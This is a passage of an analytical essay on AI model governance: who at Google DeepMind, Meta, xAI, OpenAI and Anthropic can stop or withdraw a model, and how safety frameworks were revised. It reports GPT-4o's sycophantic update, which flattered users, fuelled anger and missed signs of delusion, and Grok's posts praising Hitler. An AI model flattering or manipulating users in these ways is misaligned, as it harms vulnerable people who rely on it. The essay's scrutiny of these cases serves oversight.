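Another safeguard was lost in a reorganisation. DeepMind's health unit, which worked with British hospitals, had a panel of independent reviewers who published reports on it. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the unit, and the panel closed, although nobody had overruled its reviewers. The stated reason was that a panel designed for a British business did not suit a global one.

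### The talks about independence

The founders also tried to make DeepMind somewhat more legally independent of Google. Suleyman writes in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that they wanted to turn it into a "global interest company", with independent trustees as well as an ordinary board. Mallaby found that Hassabis and Suleyman got Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards a spin-off. Lawyers and bankers then spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind go, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026).

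Google ended the talks in April 2021, and Parmy Olson first reported this in the Wall Street Journal a month later. Singh reports that DeepMind's proposals had included a partial spin-off and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. The founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build.

Google had an argument too. It had covered DeepMind's large losses since 2014 and was eager for a commercial return, according to techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and at that rate Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted less than two years. An independent DeepMind would soon have needed another rich backer, and OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft suggests that this backer would have gained much of the influence Google gave up.

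Google's refusal of the founders' request for new powers meant that DeepMind's leaders would have to persuade Google in a later dispute over a model. The refusal did not override a safety decision, because the founders had not tried to stop anything.

### The chatbots that Google held back

Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT's release. Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot called Meena and wanted to release it in 2020. Executives refused because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2023. Google showed Meena's successor, LaMDA, only in limited demonstrations. DeepMind was also cautious. In January 2023, Hassabis told Time that DeepMind might release its chatbot, Sparrow, to a small group of testers that year, once it could do things like cite its sources.

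Because Google held back, it lost two of its best people, Shazeer and De Freitas, who left in 2021 to start their own chatbot company, Character.AI. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and bring both men back.

Google had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold back its chatbot. According to CNBC, executives told staff in December 2022 that a chatbot that made things up would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's, because users expect Google's answers to be right. A chatbot that answers questions directly also threatens the advertising next to search results. For about two years, waiting suited both the business and the safety reviewers. But the decision to wait depended on the executives' own judgement, and they could reverse it whenever waiting seemed to hurt the business.

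Holding back began to look commercially risky when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, OpenAI had rushed because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Google declared a "code red" and announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. It opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT appeared. A few months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." Mallaby writes that once consumers had taken to ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled".

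Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that members of Google's AI governance team had advised against releasing Bard, writing in a risk evaluation that it was not ready and could cause harm. It also reported that the team's leader, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

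In both versions, the reviewers advised delay and more senior people went ahead. That makes Bard the best-documented case of Google overriding safety advice on a model. The harm at issue was false or dangerous advice to users, not a catastrophe, and labelling Bard "experimental" was a real if modest concession. But a warning of something much worse would have gone up the same chain of command, to executives responsible for catching up with OpenAI.

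### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team, to "significantly accelerate" its progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Until then Google had run DeepMind as a separate company inside Alphabet, Google's parent (Patel, *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*). Hassabis became head of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, and now ran the development of Google's most important models. This gave him more say over a release than he had ever had, but he was less likely than ever to be able to take the laboratory out of the company.

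Google's case for the merger has held up well. Two teams had been competing for computing power and duplicating work. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), Hassabis put researchers into "strike teams" on shared code, and within two and a half years the merged unit's model, Gemini, outranked OpenAI's on benchmarks. In October 2024 Google also moved the team behind the Gemini app into DeepMind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in a memo that this would "enable fast deployment of our new models" (quoted in an article republished by techyes, 2024).

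These were ordinary business changes, and there is no evidence that either reversed a safety decision. But they gave Google more to lose from making one. Google gave up almost nothing by keeping Sparrow in the laboratory in 2022. Gemini now runs in Google's search engine, its cloud business and an app with more than 950 million monthly users, so the managers of all three have a reason to object to a delay.

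### Who approves a Gemini release

A DeepMind committee called the Launch Review forum "approves model releases", according to Google (2026). It is complemented by an AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board of directors. So some Alphabet directors hear about the most advanced systems, which OpenAI's directors could not count on in 2022. Google does not say that the council must also approve launches.

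The reviewers apply the rules in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. Google tests a new frontier model against these levels before its first external release. If the model has reached one, Google may release it only after "the appropriate governance function" judges the remaining risk acceptable, based on a written safety case. The framework does not identify this function or its members. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the governance section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement.

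The framework also lets reviewers consider what rivals have already released, which would matter in a dispute over stopping a model. The reasoning is that Google's release adds little risk if another public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. This is sound for a single decision, but if every company uses it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. A reviewer who wanted to hold back Gemini would have a weaker case just after a competitor released an equally dangerous model, when commercial pressure would be strongest.

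The other provision concerns use inside Google. The framework's safeguards against misuse apply only to external releases. For models that might evade human control or greatly speed up AI research, the safeguards also cover "high-risk" internal use, but the framework does not require them for further development of the model. It therefore gives little support to a DeepMind researcher who wants to pause a training run because of what the model might learn to do.

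The chain of command above the reviewers is short. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Gemini's development, reports to Pichai, and Pichai answers to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of Alphabet's votes.

### Safety documents that came late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without the safety report that normally comes with a new model. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit in 2024. Google replied that it considered the release experimental. The report came out weeks later and, according to a Fortune headline, an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". The campaign group PauseAI argued in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google had broken the pledges it signed in Seoul, and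 60 British parliamentarians backed the group's open letter.

Google said it had done the tests, and a late report does not prove that it skipped them. The dispute is more about disclosure than about who had authority over the release. Still, the public had the model for weeks before anyone outside Google could check the reasons for thinking it safe. By then, an objection could only have led to a withdrawal, which is much harder than delaying a release.

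Google did better with a later model, Gemini 4 Argon. It published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October, within about a month of announcing the model. The report runs to more than 90 pages and includes tests by outside organisations. It concludes that Argon was not significantly speeding up AI research from start to finish, although the model was automating some parts of the work.

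### Weapons, the Pentagon and the staff

In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract called Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that promise from its AI Principles in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement with James Manyika, another Google executive. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

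Hassabis, DeepMind's head, had made a ban on military use a condition of selling the laboratory, but he did not publicly resist when Google ended the promise. Either he had changed his mind or he saw no use in fighting. Google had written the principles on its own authority, so it could delete them without anyone else's approval.

In April 2026, Google agreed that the Pentagon could use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. According to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June after arguing against the deal internally for months. In May, London staff began what Nolan calls the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier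 AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service.

These events are useful evidence about how much pressure employees can apply, although they did not concern a model that Google's staff thought too dangerous to exist. At OpenAI, 97% of the staff threatened to leave together and won within days, whereas Google kept its agreement with the Pentagon. The 580 people who signed at Google were less than one per cent of Alphabet's well over 150,000 employees, and most of the company could carry on if they all quit.

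A few famous researchers can still hurt Google by leaving. In one week in June 2026, Shazeer, by then co-leader of Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic. But the employees who spoke to Nolan attributed the departures to poaching, frustration at being behind and the hope of getting rich when rival laboratories go public. This kind of pressure pushes a company to release models sooner.

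### The delays and reshuffle of 2026

In May 2026 Google promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro the next month. It missed that date and two others, and the model was still unreleased in August. None of the explanations involved safety. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google had neglected coding ability, and company sources told Axios that low morale was part of the cause (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026).

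The delay nevertheless gives some idea of how a safety delay of the same length might affect Google. The company did not run short of money, and no investor could threaten to cut off its funding, but the pressure to go faster grew. Brin had already told hundreds of employees in April that DeepMind must speed up, as Anthropic pulled ahead with its Claude Mythos model, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). Any manager would find it hard to ignore Brin because he is a co-founder with about a quarter of the votes.

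On 5 August Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over the models, the research and the Gemini app. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), Hassabis tells staff that he wanted time to influence how artificial general intelligence turns out, and Pichai writes that the two had long discussed such a role. Others saw a demotion, and *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) describes two competing readings of the move. Engineers told Nolan that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson denied this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

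Whatever its motive, the change matters for any decision to stop a model because Hassabis now advises the people who build Gemini and no longer manages them. Even before the change, Pichai could deal with Gemini's chief builder, Kavukcuoglu, without going through Hassabis. Kavukcuoglu had reported directly to Pichai since June 2025 in a second job as Google's chief AI architect, according to Semafor. In August, Kavukcuoglu told staff that they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

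Even so, Google did restrict its next flagship model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September, but only a small group of testers working on cyber defence got access. Google would widen access once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). Access would go next to paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan, and Google gave no date for a general launch (Kanchwala, 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*).

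Argon's staged launch is the closest DeepMind has come to delaying a model for safety since Sparrow. Google accepted it despite already being behind its rivals, which counts in Google's favour. But a staged launch is a mild form of withholding, because Google could advertise the model's abilities at once and expected to sell it soon. It also didn't test the harder case, in which DeepMind's leaders want to stop a model and Google's want to release it, and no such dispute has become public.

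### Meta and xAI

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg, the chair and chief executive, would settle the dispute. He owns about 13% of the company but has roughly 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He could replace all the directors if they ordered a stop that he opposed. No investor could remove him for ordering one himself, which puts him in a stronger position to do so than Pichai or Altman. He has not yet used this power to make a costly safety decision. Meta did put off the largest version of its Llama 4 model in 2025, but the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers were struggling to improve it enough.

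Elon Musk has similar power over xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. He founded it in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, but it had dropped that status by May 2024, according to CNBC. SpaceX, where Musk controls the votes, bought xAI in February 2026. In July 2025 Grok posted praise of Hitler. xAI deleted the posts, and Musk's managers chose to restrict the chatbot within hours, but the incident did not delay Grok 4, a more capable model that launched about a day later. xAI published a safety document for Grok 4 only in August.

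| Laboratory | Who can overrule its head | What could pay for a long pause |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Pichai, Alphabet's board and, if they act together, Page and Brin | Search advertising and cloud computing |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Zuckerberg | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram |
| xAI | Musk | Rocket launches and satellite internet |

### When a parent can afford to stop

A rich parent company can afford to halt a model far more easily than a start-up can. OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Axios. If it halted its best model for six months, it would have to raise about $7 billion, plus enough to replace the lost sales, from investors who might by then have doubts. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so it could cover $7 billion with less than a month's profit. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis,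 told Nolan that winning with the best model is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do very well without it.

Even if Alphabet can afford to stop a dangerous model, it may not want to, because its shareholders expect it to make money. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist until August 2026, described freedom from this pressure as an advantage of leaving. Axios reported that he told the New York Times his new public benefit corporation might sometimes choose a course that wasn't the most profitable. He was talking about scientific research, but a safety delay would meet the same objection from shareholders.

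A parent company is most likely to agree to stop a model when the model endangers its other businesses more than the delay does. A cyberattack traced to Gemini could bring lawsuits and drive away Google's cloud customers, whereas a start-up with one product has no other business to protect. Concern for its other businesses is roughly why Google held back its chatbots from 2020 to 2022. But if a rival's product threatens the parent's main source of income, as ChatGPT seemed to threaten search, the parent's wealth no longer makes it easier to stop, because executives fear losing the whole company's sales and not just the laboratory's.

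DeepMind's leaders would therefore do best to warn early, before a competitor has a similar model on sale, and to present the model as a danger to Google as a whole. If Pichai agreed, Google could hold the model back for much longer than OpenAI could, since neither investors nor a computing supplier could force Google to release it by withholding money or computing power. If he disagreed, Kavukcuoglu could appeal to the board or resign, but Pichai could appoint someone else to release the model.

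## GPT-4o: withdrawing a model that people already use

When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, it took nothing away from the public, but customers may fight to keep a model they already use. OpenAI learned this with GPT-4o. It added the model to ChatGPT in May 2024, and GPT-4o was the default for most users until August 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o within days, without apparent resistance. That August it withdrew the whole model, promised about a day later to bring it back for paying customers, and then took another six months to remove it from their accounts.

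### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI refines its chatbots partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. For the April update, the company added ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer answers that agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new ratings and other changes probably weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

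Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experienced staff to chat with the model and tried it on a small number of users. The automated results looked good and the users liked the model, but some of these staff said it "felt" slightly off. No test measured this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a popular update because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

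The testers' warning may have been more specific than OpenAI admitted. The company says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But employees told the New York Times, in an article republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. They also said users of the test version were more likely to come back daily, and The Decoder writes that management approved the release to prioritise engagement. In both OpenAI's version and the employees', the company's own experts had doubts, and the people in charge trusted the popularity figures instead. OpenAI does not say in either of its accounts whether the directors' Safety and Security Committee, which could already delay launches, heard about the doubts.

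The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

This withdrawal was easy because OpenAI had an earlier version ready to run. Users kept the same product and conversations, and nobody had used the update long enough to build much on it. Many had complained about the flattery, so restoring the old version pleased customers as well as making them safer. According to The Decoder, however, the March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, so this was only a partial remedy.

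### Retired and restored in about a day

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed eight older models, including GPT-4o, from the consumer version of ChatGPT. It gave no notice period, and existing conversations continued in GPT-5 (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). OpenAI wanted to spare users a confusing menu of models by having GPT-5 choose among its own variants automatically.

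Altman maintained that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o in every respect, but many users disagreed. Some relied on the old model for creative writing, role-play or emotional conversation. Others had built working routines around a particular model, and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions in protest, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Comments on Reddit are poor evidence of how many people cancelled, but OpenAI responded quickly. Altman wrote on Reddit around noon California time on 8 August, "ok, we hear you all on 4o," and promised to restore the model for Plus subscribers.

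By 12 August GPT-4o was back in the menu for every paying customer, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. According to *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT*, he also admitted that removing the older models so abruptly had been "a mistake". Free users did not get GPT-4o back.

Days before the launch, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It restored the model despite this known safety fault, even though a replacement was already running. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* reports that Altman wrote that some users' attachment to particular models was unusually strong and made him uneasy.

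Willison cites Casey Fiesler, a professor who pointed out that people who rely on a chatbot for life advice need a more careful one, but that suddenly losing the old one could also hurt them. This was a reasonable argument for bringing GPT-4o back, and it is a good reason to withdraw such a model gradually. But Altman said usage would determine how long GPT-4o stayed, and he did not make its return depend on fixing the fault.

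### The final retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days is rather short for "plenty of notice". The company said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used.

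OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. The company left this reason out of its announcement. Stating it publicly could have helped plaintiffs who were already suing over the model.

Fortune (2026) estimated that the 0.1% of users who chose GPT-4o amounted to about 100,000 people, while To Vima said it could be hundreds of thousands. The percentage understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI calculated it as a share of all its users. Only customers paying at least $20 a month had access to GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat.

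The remaining users were strongly attached to GPT-4o and complained that GPT-5.2 had extra guardrails that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with the older model. One wrote that other models could say "I love you" but "only GPT‑4o made me feel it". This time OpenAI did not back down. If 100,000 people had cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions, the company would have lost $24 million a year in revenue, a tiny fraction of the loss it already expected for 2026.

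Business, enterprise and education customers got more time than individuals and could keep using GPT-4o in custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still build it into their own products after that, so even the final retirement was not a complete withdrawal. Willison had suggested in August that determined users might move to other chat services built on the model.

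### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

On 26 August 2025, less than three weeks after Altman promised to restore GPT-4o, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Altman. Seven more suits followed on 6 November. Four came from the families of people who had died at ages from 17 to 48, and three from people who said that ChatGPT had caused them delusions. All eight suits concern GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025, according to the plaintiffs' petition, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that the model's memory for intimate details, human-like manner and readiness to agree made users psychologically dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of testing the model too little and failing to warn people.

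In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI offered the Raine family its sympathy but said they had quoted their son's chats selectively, without important context about his mental health and circumstances. In court it blamed "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT, among other things, as quoted by LexisNexis. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts had come out in court.

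That request is reasonable. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and some would have become ill or died by suicide whatever the chatbot wrote, so each case depends on the full record of the conversations and the person's life. But OpenAI's admissions about sycophancy and missed signs of delusion make the general complaint about GPT-4o hard to dismiss.

The courts have moved slowly. On 3 February 2026 a judge grouped twelve cases into one proceeding in San Francisco and paused them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

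In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old boy. It expects them to join the San Francisco proceeding. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that month, as Florida had in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states cite sycophancy as one way in which OpenAI built dependency, but their complaints extend well beyond GPT-4o to matters such as children's data.

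The plaintiffs object to much the same qualities that other users wanted back, but pressure from those users reached OpenAI much faster. The chief executive answered annoyed subscribers in about a day. Nearly a year after the first lawsuit, the court was still deciding which lawyers would lead. An executive who responds to whichever pressure comes first will therefore tend to keep a popular model running.

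### How dependence builds up

| | April 2025 | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI withdrew | An update to GPT-4o | GPT-4o, for all consumer accounts | GPT-4o, for the paying customers who still had it |
| How long people had been able to use it | Up to five days | About 15 months | About 21 months |
| Notice | None | None | 15 days |
| Replacement | The previous version | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
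| Result | The withdrawal held | OpenAI reversed it for paying customers | The withdrawal held |

No one depends on a new model on its first day, but people then adjust their habits to it, companies write software around its quirks, and some users come to treat it as a friend. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 500 million in late April 2025 to 700 million in early August, or roughly 60 million a month. If one in a thousand new users became strongly attached to GPT-4o, each month of delay would have added 60,000 people likely to resist its withdrawal. Existing users would also have become more attached.

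Dependence can also shrink, but only if the company gives people an alternative. Between August and February, OpenAI made GPT-5 and its successors the default and kept GPT-4o available only to paying users, through a submenu. Most people gradually stopped using the old model, so the second retirement affected far fewer people than the first. That took six months, and a company would not have that long if it discovered that a model was helping people plan attacks.

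Nobody claimed that GPT-4o could cause a catastrophe. The alleged harm fell on individual users, and OpenAI had no emergency that would justify ignoring its customers. Executives with evidence of a coming catastrophe would have a much better reason to hold firm, and many users would presumably accept it, so OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 is weak evidence of how it would act in that case. But customers could also resist more strongly. A model that helps a few people build weapons may work perfectly for everyone else. Businesses that relied on it for daily work would lose much more than a familiar tone, and they would have contracts to enforce.

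### What a company can prepare

The most useful preparation is a fallback model that is ready to run and lacks the dangerous feature. The previous version often works, as it did in April 2025, but it may have the same fault if the company discovers the problem late. The fallback also has to do what customers use the model it replaces for. OpenAI had GPT-5 ready in August and considered it superior, but had overlooked the conversational style that many people valued in GPT-4o. A company should test the fallback with real users before needing it, and check that it has enough computing power to move everyone across at once.

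Staged access limits how many people come to depend on a model before its faults appear. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes let volunteers try a new version before launch, and would block launches over bad behaviour even when user tests looked good. The second promise matters more, since OpenAI had already tried the April update on a small group and launched it because they approved. A small first stage only helps if the company measures the right thing and is willing to stop at that stage.

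Notice terms need more care because they can hinder an emergency withdrawal. OpenAI promises developers advance notice before it retires a model from their service, and Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" gave consumers a similar expectation. This gives customers time to adapt to routine retirements, but the contract should let the company cut off access to a dangerous model immediately and state what the customer will get instead. Customers are much more likely to agree to those terms before they depend on the model.

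## Written promises to stop, and how companies revised them

Companies also prepare for stop decisions by stating in their safety frameworks what would trigger one. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices fall past a fixed level. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the exchanges chose that level in calm conditions, so nobody has to choose it in a panic. But exchanges answer to a regulator for their rules, whereas an AI company writes its own framework, judges its own compliance and can change the text.

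### One threshold, step by step

Anthropic (2026) describes its original rules as "if-then" commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must put stronger safeguards in place. To apply such a rule, the company needs a test for whether the model has reached the threshold and a person or body to decide what happens next.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon of either kind.

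OpenAI's staff first give a new model automated tests, for example on correcting mistakes in laboratory procedures. If the results are worrying, experts can examine the model more closely. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI employees, then assesses whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, OpenAI needs safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security against theft of the model. The group reviews the evidence that these safeguards work and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. At the Critical threshold, the safeguards must be in place even during development, so OpenAI may have to pause training. OpenAI gave an Astra model this rating in 2026.

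The test of whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help in building a weapon is a weak point, because nobody can measure that help precisely and no company can ask novices to build a real one. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. This was cautious, but OpenAI still launched the product. A chief executive facing a much more expensive safeguard could use the same uncertainty to argue that the model was below the threshold.

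### How twelve frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a reason for each score. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

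The frameworks were vaguest about the decision to stop. Most companies described major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and often did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive with specific responsibility for risk. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which makes it hard for a director to show that a release would exceed the company's limit.

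Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored what companies had written, not whether the companies followed it. They also assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a company would stop. Anthropic's framework scored highest, but about two months after the study came out, the company dropped the framework's clearest promise.

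### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

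Anthropic says the promise pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons in time for the third level, which it activated in May 2025. It says it did this at reasonable cost.

Anthropic had also been loosening the policy for some time. In October 2024 it replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was well short of a threshold. It also doubled the longest interval between full rounds of testing to six months, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that some of them lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025, the month it activated the third level, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It may have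 been, but because Anthropic changed the standard just as it took effect, the company was no longer committing itself in advance.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy that set the threshold.

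### The February 2026 revision

The old wording in the table comes from Firstpost and the new wording from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0.

| | Before 24 February 2026 | From 24 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | "delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only in two situations that depend on rivals |
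| Strict safeguards for very capable models | Anthropic required them of itself | Anthropic recommends them to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Effect of rivals' behaviour | Normally none, though Anthropic reserved the right to drop commitments that rivals did not share | Decides whether Anthropic has promised to delay |
| Public explanation | Reports on whether models had reached thresholds | A Risk Report every three to six months, with Anthropic's reasons for going ahead |

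Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial could help, but more powerful models were available by the time one finished. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Some safeguards at the higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the research institute RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's intent.

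Anthropic also argued that a careful company that paused alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace of development. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, and many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to seriously interfere with its business.

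Anthropic had always said it might revise the policy, and doing so openly was better than keeping the old text and quietly reinterpreting it. But its argument about impossible safeguards is a weak reason for dropping the pause, because the old promise was meant for exactly the case in which Anthropic could not implement the necessary safeguards. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic kept its promise while compliance was manageable and gave it up when it expected compliance to become very burdensome.

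### Later changes and the first threshold

Anthropic revised the policy at least four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought appropriate. Its leaders would have that freedom without any policy, so the clarification created no new obligation.

The same update clarified the threshold for AI research, which a model reaches if it could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic meant progress in AI's abilities, not the productivity of its researchers. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, gives an example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The threshold is high enough that a company could be automating much of its research well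 before reaching it.

Other changes affected who sees the evidence. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake that elects most of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. But Anthropic reduced staff access to the full report, which it had promised in the February version to all employees with regular clearance. In version 3.4, it promises the full report to at least 200 people and a lightly edited copy to the others.

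In November Anthropic announced that it had reached the AI research threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, according to a company filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had reached the threshold, but it was uncertain.

Under the February rules, reaching this threshold does not automatically stop anything. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if it removes important details from the public Risk Report. It must delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show it has contained the risk. Neither would be easy to establish with several companies building frontier models.

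Anthropic's leaders can still choose to stop. On 30 November CyberScoop reported that the company was delaying its next model by six weeks to improve safeguards against hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The February policy has no separate threshold for hacking, so the decision seems to have come more from the executives' judgement than from the company's written promises.

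### Clauses about rivals

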